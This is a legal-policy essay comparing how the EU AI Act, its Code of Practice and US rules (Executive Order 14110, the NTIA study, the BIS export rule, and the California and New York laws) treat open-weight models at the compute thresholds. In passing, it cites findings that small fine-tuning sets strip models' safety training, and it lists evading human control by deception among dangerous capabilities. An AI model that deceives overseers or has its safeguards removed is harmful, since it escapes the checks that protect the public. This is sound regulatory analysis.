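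The Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it, but once the weights are public, the provider can apply these only to future copies. The provider must also update its Model Report when it has good reason to think that the report's justification has been undermined. Further training, access to new tools or more computation during use could undermine it, and outsiders can supply all of these without telling the provider. A sensible first report would already assume that someone will.

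### Incidents on servers the provider cannot see

*Article 55* requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". This could look impossible if an attacker runs a modified copy of an open model on a rented server and uses it to break into a company's network. The model's provider has no logs and no account to trace, and the police identify the model and contact the provider only four months later.

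In the Code the deadline runs from the provider's awareness that its model was involved, not from the attack:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

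The provider in the example would have five days from the call to report, so it would not have missed the deadline during the four months. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is also enough to require a report.

A provider cannot avoid the duty by ignoring what happens to its model. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and people who modify the model to report incidents. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums, among other methods. If the provider also runs its own service with the model, it must monitor that too. An open-weight provider can do all of this, but the Code only requires monitoring to be "appropriate", so it is unclear how hard a provider must look for incidents that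 nobody reports to it.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and the chain of events as far as the provider knows them, and what the provider intends to do. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due 60 days after resolution and should analyze the cause and include the relevant inputs and outputs. If the incident involved a private copy of the model, only the attacker, the victim or the police are likely to have those inputs and outputs, but the provider can still help investigators and warn other users.

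It is also unclear when the provider of an open model may stop monitoring it. The Code defines monitoring as lasting until the model is retired from being made available on the market. A provider can retire a hosted model by shutting it down, but copies of an open model may remain on other people's sites for years after the provider deletes the official one. The definition does not settle whether the provider must keep monitoring the model while those copies are available.

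### Security for weights meant for publication

*Article 55* makes no exception to the cybersecurity duty for weights that the provider intends to release, so read literally, it requires providers to protect weights that anybody may download. The Code resolves this by requiring protection for a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted" (Samwald and colleagues).

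Before that date, the duty makes sense even for an open model. The provider may not have finished testing or adding safeguards and may yet decide not to publish, a choice it would lose if a thief released the weights early. The provider must plan for attackers inside the company and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This could be a heavy burden for a small developer that expects to publish the same weights within weeks. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies shorten their Model Reports, but it doesn't relax their security requirements in a comparable, general way.

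A developer might release a model that refuses harmful requests and keep a more dangerous version for internal tests. The unpublished version presumably still needs protection, because the Code's definition of "model" refers to the relevant version or versions as the context requires.

After publication, somebody could replace the official file with a doctored one. The Code's security commitment concerns theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and no longer applies to the published weights. But the statutory duty of cybersecurity protection "for the general-purpose AI model" arguably covers the integrity of the provider's own download page.

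An open release can also affect competitors. A signatory need not apply the Code's security commitment to any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. So when one company publishes a very capable model, other companies may stop protecting their weaker models under this part of the Code, even if the published model was unsafe to release.

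### The timetable and a model from 2024

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a model above 10^25 FLOP on that date, and intended to release it later, had two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summer's amendments to the Act left that deadline in place, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

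Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the threshold, and Meta published its weights in 2024. If that release placed the model on the EU market, the transition gives Meta until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, so it should also cover a version that Meta trained further from the same pre-training run. It would not cover a model from a new run first placed on the EU market after 2 August 2025.

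Meta could still evaluate the 2024 model, write a report on it and set up a channel for incidents. It is too late to assess the model's risks before release or add safeguards to copies that people downloaded years ago. Under the Code, Meta no longer has a duty to secure the published weights. The Commission says providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible or disproportionate. But providers must explain such cases in their copyright policy and training-data summary, which suggests that the exception covers training data and not dangerous capabilities.

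Meta might also avoid the classification altogether. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If Meta notified in 2027, its model would be three years old. Training compute of nearly four times the threshold would count against Meta, but benchmark results should show the model far behind that year's leading models.

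Under the Code, an older model can serve as a safe reference without going through the new assessment process. It must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, the provider must know enough about it, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore use its own 2024 open model as the reference for a later model that is no more capable.

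### Enforcement so far

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice for checking compliance, and says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. If discussions are not enough, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require measures to reduce risk, or order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open weights should make a model easier to evaluate but a recall much less effective.

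The Commission first used its formal powers in August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Another briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak had already reported the requests by then.

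The Mondaq briefing describes two sets of questions from the Commission. One set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal discussions. The other covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. An open-weight provider would have most to explain about monitoring, but the Commission has not named the companies it asked, so it is not publicly known whether any open-weight provider had to answer those questions.

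Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company's absence from the list would therefore not show that the Commission was satisfied with it.

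Designations would in principle be easier for outsiders to follow, because Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure publication of a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither of the Commission's two statements on the start of enforcement identifies an open-weight model that a provider has notified or contested, or that the Commission has designated. Open-weight providers may still have sent notifications, since these need not be public when they are made.

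## The open-source exemption and why it ends at the systemic-risk line

Below the systemic-risk line, a model's licence matters because the AI Act exempts qualifying open-source models from some of the duties that apply to other general-purpose models. A model does not qualify merely because it is free. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is a provider even if it charges nothing.

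### What the exemption covers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the ordinary duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give other documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Article 53(2) exempts qualifying open-source providers from both documentation duties, but they must still have the copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities.

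Article 54(6) also exempts providers of open-source models based outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Under the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A research group outside the EU might struggle to find a representative for a model that earns no money.

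The copyright policy and the summary are still required because publishing a model reveals little about its training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. A user can inspect every parameter of an open model without learning whether the developer trained it on a particular novel. EU copyright law allows rights holders to opt their works out of text and data mining, and the policy must include a way to identify and respect those opt-outs.

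Open-source developers cannot treat the summary as a formality. One set of the Commission's formal requests in August 2026 concerned missing summaries, partly so that copyright holders could find out whether developers had used their work, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An open-source licence would not have excused a developer from such a request.

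The negotiators had already divided the duties this way in an earlier draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52c*, which exempted open models from everything in the paragraph except the copyright policy and the training summary. inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the exemption as largely formal, since these two substantial duties remain. That seems too harsh for a foreign developer, which does not have to find a representative, but it is closer to the truth for a European developer that publishes detailed technical reports anyway.

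Open-source developers get more generous treatment when they release tools, services or components "other than general-purpose AI models". According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, these developers should not owe duties to the companies that build on their work, and legislators only encourage them to write documentation.

### The conditions

A model qualifies for the exemption only if it has a free and open-source licence, its developer does not monetise it, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Under the Commission's guidelines, the licence must grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

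Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying. The European Commission lets developers verify users as a reasonable security measure, but developers may not discriminate unfairly between users, for example by country of origin. Anyone must also be free to alter the model and pass it on. The licence may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same or comparable terms, or it may let them turn the model into a closed product.

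Restrictions on use are harder to judge. An April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, allowed only conditions on credit and comparable distribution terms. The final version also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer that forbids people to design weapons with its model can therefore probably keep the exemption. A developer with a long acceptable-use policy that also forbids gambling services is less likely to keep it. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, treats acceptable-use restrictions as generally disqualifying, except for proportionate safety terms.

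The Commission also relaxed the rule on charging after the consultation. The draft required the model to be free "along with its associated services". The final guidelines allow paid support, premium versions and extra tools, as long as nobody has to buy them to use the model. A developer can publish its weights and sell access to its own hosted copy without losing the exemption. It loses the exemption if it charges for commercial or large-scale use, or requires people to buy support or training to get the model.

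This is hard to reconcile with *Recital 103*, as published on the European Commission's website, which denies the exemption to components that their makers monetise, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this would exclude many of the companies that publish large models, because they sell related services. Uploading a model to an open repository does not count as monetisation, and transactions between microenterprises are exempt, but neither point helps a large company with a paid API. Neither the recital nor the guidelines are binding, so a commercial developer's exemption depends on the courts accepting the Commission's milder reading.

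The Commission can also treat personal data as payment, for example when a download page requires a name and an email address that the developer then uses for marketing. It accepts the collection of personal data only if the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it.

Finally, the developer must publish enough information for others to use the weights. This information must cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and cannot do, and the tools and settings needed to build it into a product. Because the training data can stay private, inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist and points out that it does not guarantee that anyone can replicate a model in practice.

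### Four licences

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the licensed work as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The licence grants all the necessary rights, and its only real condition is a form of credit, so it should qualify. According to the guide on Hugging Face, MIT and Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, are likely to qualify, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of a partly exempt model. To get the exemption, DeepSeek would also have to publish adequate usage information, and its paid API would have to count as an optional service.

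Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a closer case. Moonshot released it in 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added requirement that commercial products using the model prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Commission lists "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence, and Moonshot's clause depends on scale. But the Commission's example is a requirement to obtain a further licence, whereas Moonshot asks only for credit, which *Recital 102*, in ai-act-law.eu's copy, allows a licence to require. If a developer may require credit from every user, it is hard to see why it may not require it from only the largest.

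The licence therefore probably qualifies. But a prominent display in a product's interface arguably goes beyond ordinary attribution, which usually means naming the authors and keeping their copyright notice. It also gives Moonshot free advertising. The guidelines do not specify how conspicuous a credit may be.

Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License fails more clearly. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This is almost exactly the Commission's example. Few companies are that large, but the licence must give the rights to anyone. Meta's terms for Llama 4 go further and withhold the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The Commission would presumably also regard that as a failure of access.

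Meta must therefore provide the full documentation even for a small model with such a licence, and the guide on Hugging Face gives Llama 3-8B as an example. inno3 complains that the Act's definition invites "open washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while restricting its use, and names Llama among its examples. Under the Commission's later guidelines, however, calling Llama open does not exempt Meta from these duties. Meta would have all of the same duties for Llama 3.1 405B even under the MIT licence, because the model's training compute is well above 10^25 FLOP.

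Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence for research and other non-commercial use, and offered businesses separate terms. The restriction on use disqualifies the licence from the open-source exemption, and the Commission also treats free academic use combined with paid commercial use as monetisation.

A research-only licence is different from the Act's exclusion for research. The Act does not apply at all to a model that its developer made and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion depends on the developer's purpose, whereas a research-only licence restricts what other people may do with the model. A university that publishes a model purely as a scientific result may therefore be outside the Act under any licence. The Act does apply to a company that sells its model to businesses, even if it gives researchers a free copy.

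### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose two American companies each release a language model under the MIT licence, publish full usage information and do not monetise the model. The first company trained its model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has not designated the first model as having systemic risk, and the second company has not successfully contested the presumption that its model does.

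| Duty | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU | Exempt | Required before release |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Required | Required |
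| Notification to the Commission | Does not apply | Required within two weeks |
| Article 55 duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security | Do not apply | Required |

Only the first three rows show the exemption ending, because the Act has no open-source exemption from notification or from Article 55. If legislators deleted the last sentence of Article 53(2), which contains the cut-off, the larger model's provider would have less paperwork but would still have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

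The larger model used about 22% more compute, which is less than the error the Commission allows in each estimate. If the first company's estimate were 20% too low and the second's 20% too high, the supposedly smaller model would have used more compute, even though both companies could have made their estimates in good faith.

The exemption also removes some of the evidence that would show whether a model qualifies for it. The company at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duty to prepare the technical documentation that would record its compute. It is close enough to the threshold for the figure to matter, so a careful company in its position would keep the records anyway.

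A model loses the exemption when it is classified as having systemic risk, and training compute is only the usual basis for that classification. The smaller model's provider would lose the exemption if the Commission designated the model. If the larger model's provider persuaded the Commission that its model had no systemic risk, the exemption should come back, since nothing else in Article 53(2) would exclude the model.

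The guide on Hugging Face, published in August 2025, listed "currently no examples" in its table for models with both systemic risk and an open-source licence. By the guide's count, the cut-off did not yet apply to any model released under a qualifying licence.

### The reasons in the recitals

Recital 102 favours open-source models on two grounds: they contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and they are already transparent because their weights, architecture and usage information are published. The scope of the exemption fits the transparency ground much better than the innovation ground. An open model near the frontier probably does more for research than a small one, so an exemption meant to reward innovation would have no obvious reason to stop at 10^25 FLOP. The exemption removes only duties to explain the model, as one based on transparency should.

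The legislators concluded in Recital 104 that openness was not "a sufficient reason" to excuse providers of models with systemic risk from the Act, but they gave no argument for this there. *Recital 112*, in ai-act-law.eu's copy, comes closest to supplying one. It mainly concerns the early notice that providers give the AI Office, which it describes as especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

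Taken together, the recitals suggest an argument that begins with the difference between describing a danger and reducing it. A model that can find exploitable flaws in widely used software can do so however well it is documented. Publication gives users information but plainly does not directly remove any of the model's abilities. Whether it reduces the danger indirectly, by letting outsiders discover problems, is more contested.

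The argument then relies on the developer being unable to undo a release. Recital 112 is rightly worded with caution here, because the developer can still test the model, report incidents and warn people. But the safeguards in downloaded copies are weak. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

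If publishing a model leaves its dangerous abilities in place, and the developer cannot withdraw them later, the developer needs to look for them before publishing. This supports a duty to check, and EU law goes no further, since a provider may publish without waiting for approval. The argument also depends on the checks being good enough to find the danger, and on 10^25 FLOP picking out roughly the right models. The latter condition concerns compute as a measure and has little to do with open source.

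This is a good reason to apply Article 55 to open models, but a weaker reason to remove their documentation exemption, as the cut-off does. If open weights make certain documents redundant for a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the weights are no less informative for one trained with 1.1 × 10^25.

The technical documentation for the AI Office is the easiest of these duties to defend. The AI Office has to judge whether a developer looked for serious risks, and the weights do not show how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran or what it found. The representative is also useful because its tasks include checking that a foreign provider has met the Article 55 duties, and the AI Office can question it directly.

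The case for ending the exemption at the systemic-risk line is weakest for the documents that go to other companies. Much of their content overlaps with the usage information that an open-source developer must publish anyway. They mainly add information about the training and test data, such as its sources and how the developer selected it. A company building on a very capable model might well want this information, but it would want it just as much for a slightly less capable model. A better justification may be that a developer that has already prepared the AI Office's documentation can produce the extra document with little more work.

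### Objections to the cut-off

Supporters of open release often regard publishing a model's weights as a safety measure. Anyone can then examine the weights without asking permission, including researchers whom the developer would never have hired and who have no reason to protect its reputation. They may find dangerous behaviour that the developer's own tests missed. On this view, the law should encourage developers to release powerful models openly, and extra duties at 10^25 FLOP discourage them from doing so.

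Outside scrutiny is a real benefit of open weights, but it comes too late for the model being examined. Outside researchers can start work on the public weights only when everyone else can. If they discover a dangerous ability a month later, they can warn people and help the developer with its next model, but they can't change the copies already in circulation. A developer can get much of the same scrutiny earlier by giving selected outsiders access before release. Article 55 does not prevent it from publishing the weights afterwards, so the law allows both prior checks and outside scrutiny.

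Another objection is that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as capable, however dangerous both are. Gomes makes the related point that capable open models are already in circulation, and one jurisdiction acting alone is unlikely to contain their spread. A developer in Europe might then have to comply with the duties while users download a Chinese model instead. The Act does apply to foreign providers that place models on the EU market, but it cannot regulate downloads outside the EU.

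EU law already takes some account of what other models can do, since a provider can contest the presumption in Article 51 by showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. But that comparison includes hosted models, so it does not measure how much an open release adds to what people can already download. If an open model matched both the frontier and several existing open models, its provider would have a strong argument that the release added little risk, but that argument would do little to rebut the presumption.

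There is good reason not to rely only on added risk, though. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release looks harmless beside its predecessor, but ten releases together may amount to a large change. A mistaken release would also lower the standard for later ones. The Code of Practice sensibly addresses this by letting a provider use an earlier model for comparison only if that model qualifies as a safe reference.

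The complaint that the rules favour companies with hosted models is stronger. An open-weight provider cannot rely on a host's logs and filters, and may decide that not publishing is the simplest way to comply. Gomes warns that restricting open weights without a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Countries with little computing hardware would suffer most. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI models usually run on.

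The evidence for this displacement is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in one survey 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples concern people getting around bans, but the EU has not banned open release. Neither helps to estimate the relevant number, which is how many developers would stop publishing because of the duties.

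Gomes also points out that hosted models share the weakness that worries critics of open weights. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a hosted model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This supports applying the same duties to both kinds of model, as the Act does, but it does not show that the risks are equal, because OpenAI can close the account or withdraw the service. Exempting open models from Article 55 would encourage companies to avoid safety duties by choosing the form of release they control least. If some duties fit open models badly, it makes more sense to adjust those duties, as the Code does by ending the security commitment on publication.

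Small developers object that compliance may force them to take people away from research, while a large company can hire lawyers and testers. The threshold is currently high enough to address much of this concern, since a hobbyist is unlikely to be able to pay for a training run at 10^25 FLOP. But a university consortium could reach it with donated time on a public supercomputer and have almost no money for compliance.

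Such a consortium may be able to avoid these obligations. The research exclusion covers a model developed solely for science. Otherwise, a non-profit might not count as a provider if its release is not part of a commercial activity, although the guide on Hugging Face describes the boundaries as unsettled and likely to be decided case by case. The guide also suggests that the developer of a very large research model could contest the model's classification by showing that it is less capable than other models without systemic risk. The developer would still have to notify the Commission and assemble the evidence.

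Small companies that build on open models have the opposite interest, because they are entitled to documentation about a model's testing and the source and selection of its training data only if the model is above the systemic-risk line. Otherwise they have to rely on the public usage information and the training summary, even when they are building a medical or recruitment product that brings demanding duties of its own.

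## The US line at 10^26 and its treatment of open weights

US law has no open-source exemption like the one in Article 53 of the AI Act. It has had less need of one, because most US rules tied to training compute require developers to report or publish something but let them decide whether to release a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, but by then a California bill and a federal export rule had also used the threshold. Three states have since put it into statutes.

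### What the 2023 order required

Biden's order defined a class of models by what they could do and used compute as a temporary way to identify them. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception.

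This definition suits downloadable models rather well. It covers models that someone else could easily make dangerous, as well as models whose makers have added safeguards against dangerous uses. A developer therefore could not have argued that its open model fell outside the class because the model refused harmful requests.

Because a model's capabilities can be tested only once it is finished, Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions.

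A university laboratory could afford to reach the lower interim line of 10^23, which covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA or protein sequences. That much computation cost about $70,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. It is doubtful whether a university had to report such a model, though. The duty to report models applied to "companies", while the duty to report large computing clusters applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so the drafters apparently meant the first group to be narrower. The interim line also applied to "any model" above it and did not repeat the minimum of tens of billions of parameters, so a protein model with five billion parameters could have crossed it without being a dual-use foundation model.

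The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty applied to a company that was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to. The company had to report its training plans, security measures and red-team results, as well as who owned and possessed the weights and what it had done to meet safety objectives.

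NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, a company had to report the results of any red-team tests it had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but a company that had conducted none had no results to report.

A company that planned to publish its weights had to file the same reports as one that planned to keep them. The reporting section required it to describe its security measures but set no minimum standard for them, and did not require a licence, waiting period or approval before release. The question about who possessed the weights would have become largely pointless once they were published, because anyone could obtain them.

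Biden also directed the Secretary to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, combined with a minimum size for the computing cluster. The US government might then have learned about a foreign open-weight model months before its release, if the developer rented chips from an American cloud company.

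The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No open-weight model is publicly known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold before then, so as far as outsiders can tell, the reporting duty never applied to a finished one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used less than two-fifths of the threshold compute, and DeepSeek-V3, released less than a month before the revocation, used about a thirtieth. Companies reported to the government and not to the public, so one may have declared a plan for a larger open model without outsiders knowing.

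### The NTIA study of open weights

The order dealt with open weights in a separate section, which mentions no compute threshold. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and report back. The consultation had to cover the removal of safeguards, the benefits to innovation and safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) on 30 July.

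In its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them.

NTIA reached this answer by assessing what it called marginal risk. Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes this as assessing the specific risks of open weights and leaving aside the general risks of AI. If an open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the total risk is the harm a user might do with that explanation. The marginal risk is the harm beyond what the same user could already have done with a textbook, a search engine or a hosted model. An open model that explains no more than the textbook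 adds little or no risk, but it adds a good deal if the textbook is vague, the hosted model refuses, and a user can strip the refusals from the open model. Benefits should be assessed the same way, by counting only research or products that a hosted model could not have supported.

The test is sensible, but it accounts only for the alternatives that exist when someone applies it. NTIA supported developers who chose to publish weights "at this time", but acknowledged this limitation and said its report offered relatively little insight into future releases. It therefore wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence continuously, and to keep the option of restricting access to later models.

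The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reproduces a list of proposed measurements, including the lag between when a capability appears in the leading proprietary models and when it appears in open ones. Much of the plan depends on this lag. If open models trail by a year, officials have about a year to watch how people use a new ability while it exists only on servers that a provider can switch off. If they trail by a few weeks, or if the most capable model is itself open, officials have hardly any warning. The recommendation also had no legal force. Leaving open weights unrestricted required no action, but monitoring them required staff, money and an administration that wanted the information.

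### An export rule for closed weights only

A week before the order was revoked, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned the export of AI chips, but it also put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the new classification, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained using more than 10^26 operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control models whose weights are freely available to the public.

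BIS was also worried that a customer of an American cloud company might train a controlled model in the United States and then send the weights abroad, so it added a warning sign for these companies. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the warning sign applies when a company helps train a controlled model for an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in certain foreign destinations.

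Export controls work by deciding who may receive an item. Once anyone can download it, there is no recipient left to refuse, and American export rules have long exempted published information for that reason. A company could therefore have broken the law by sending the weights of a 2 × 10^26 model to one customer in a restricted country, but not by posting the same weights publicly. To cover open weights, BIS would have had to restrict publication itself, less than six months after NTIA had advised against doing so.

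The rule could therefore have kept advanced models from foreign rivals only if American companies chose not to publish them. Relying on that choice was reasonable in January 2025, when no open model was known to exceed 10^26 operations, but it assumed, as NTIA had, that closed models would stay ahead.

BIS (2025) made the rule effective on publication but gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it, including the control on weights. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would formally rescind the rule later and told its officials not to enforce it, so in practice exporters never had to comply with that control.

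### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was much more demanding than either federal measure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The cost test would have raised the effective threshold as computation became cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million was already enough to pay for 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computation halved, a developer could have trained with nearly 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

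SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. This prohibition and the developer's duty of reasonable care also applied to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and versions that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. A hosted provider can see most of its derivatives, but an open-weight developer would have had to judge before publishing what strangers might later do to the model. The bill did not exempt open models, though legislators met one practical objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

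Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group whose recommendations guided the next bill, SB 53, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

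SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test and the prohibition. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick. The law considers the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost, and calls a developer with revenue above $500 million a "large frontier developer". The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

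### New York and Illinois

New York made the same change within a single law. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 line with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates). The amendment replaced the cost test with California's definitions and dropped the prohibition.

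The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no clause on open weights, so their treatment depends on its general definitions. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes posting the weights. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning by "the developer", so the developer's total apparently does not grow when others fine-tune its published model. A large developer must explain how it secures its weights only if they are "unreleased". The security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice similarly ends when the weights are published.

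New York applies the act only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This probably excludes very few open models, since one New Yorker running a downloaded copy seems to be enough for the act to apply. The act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That matters more for open models, because the company that serves an open model to the public is often not the one that trained it.

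The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not an earlier open model that provides it. NTIA's approach would allow a comparison with anything else people can use, including other models. The RAISE Act's rule prevents developers from using one careless release to excuse the next, but a developer may have to report a risk that it could not have reduced by keeping its own model private.

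The rules on incidents fit open weights less well. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and one person is injured as a result, the developer must report it. The licence for a published model normally authorises access and modification, so this requirement mostly doesn't apply. Suppose an attacker uses a downloaded copy to disable a hospital's computers and three patients die. Unless the damage exceeds $1 billion or the model was out of control, the developer may have nothing to report, even if the police tell it what happened.

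New York's one real condition on release is that large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety.

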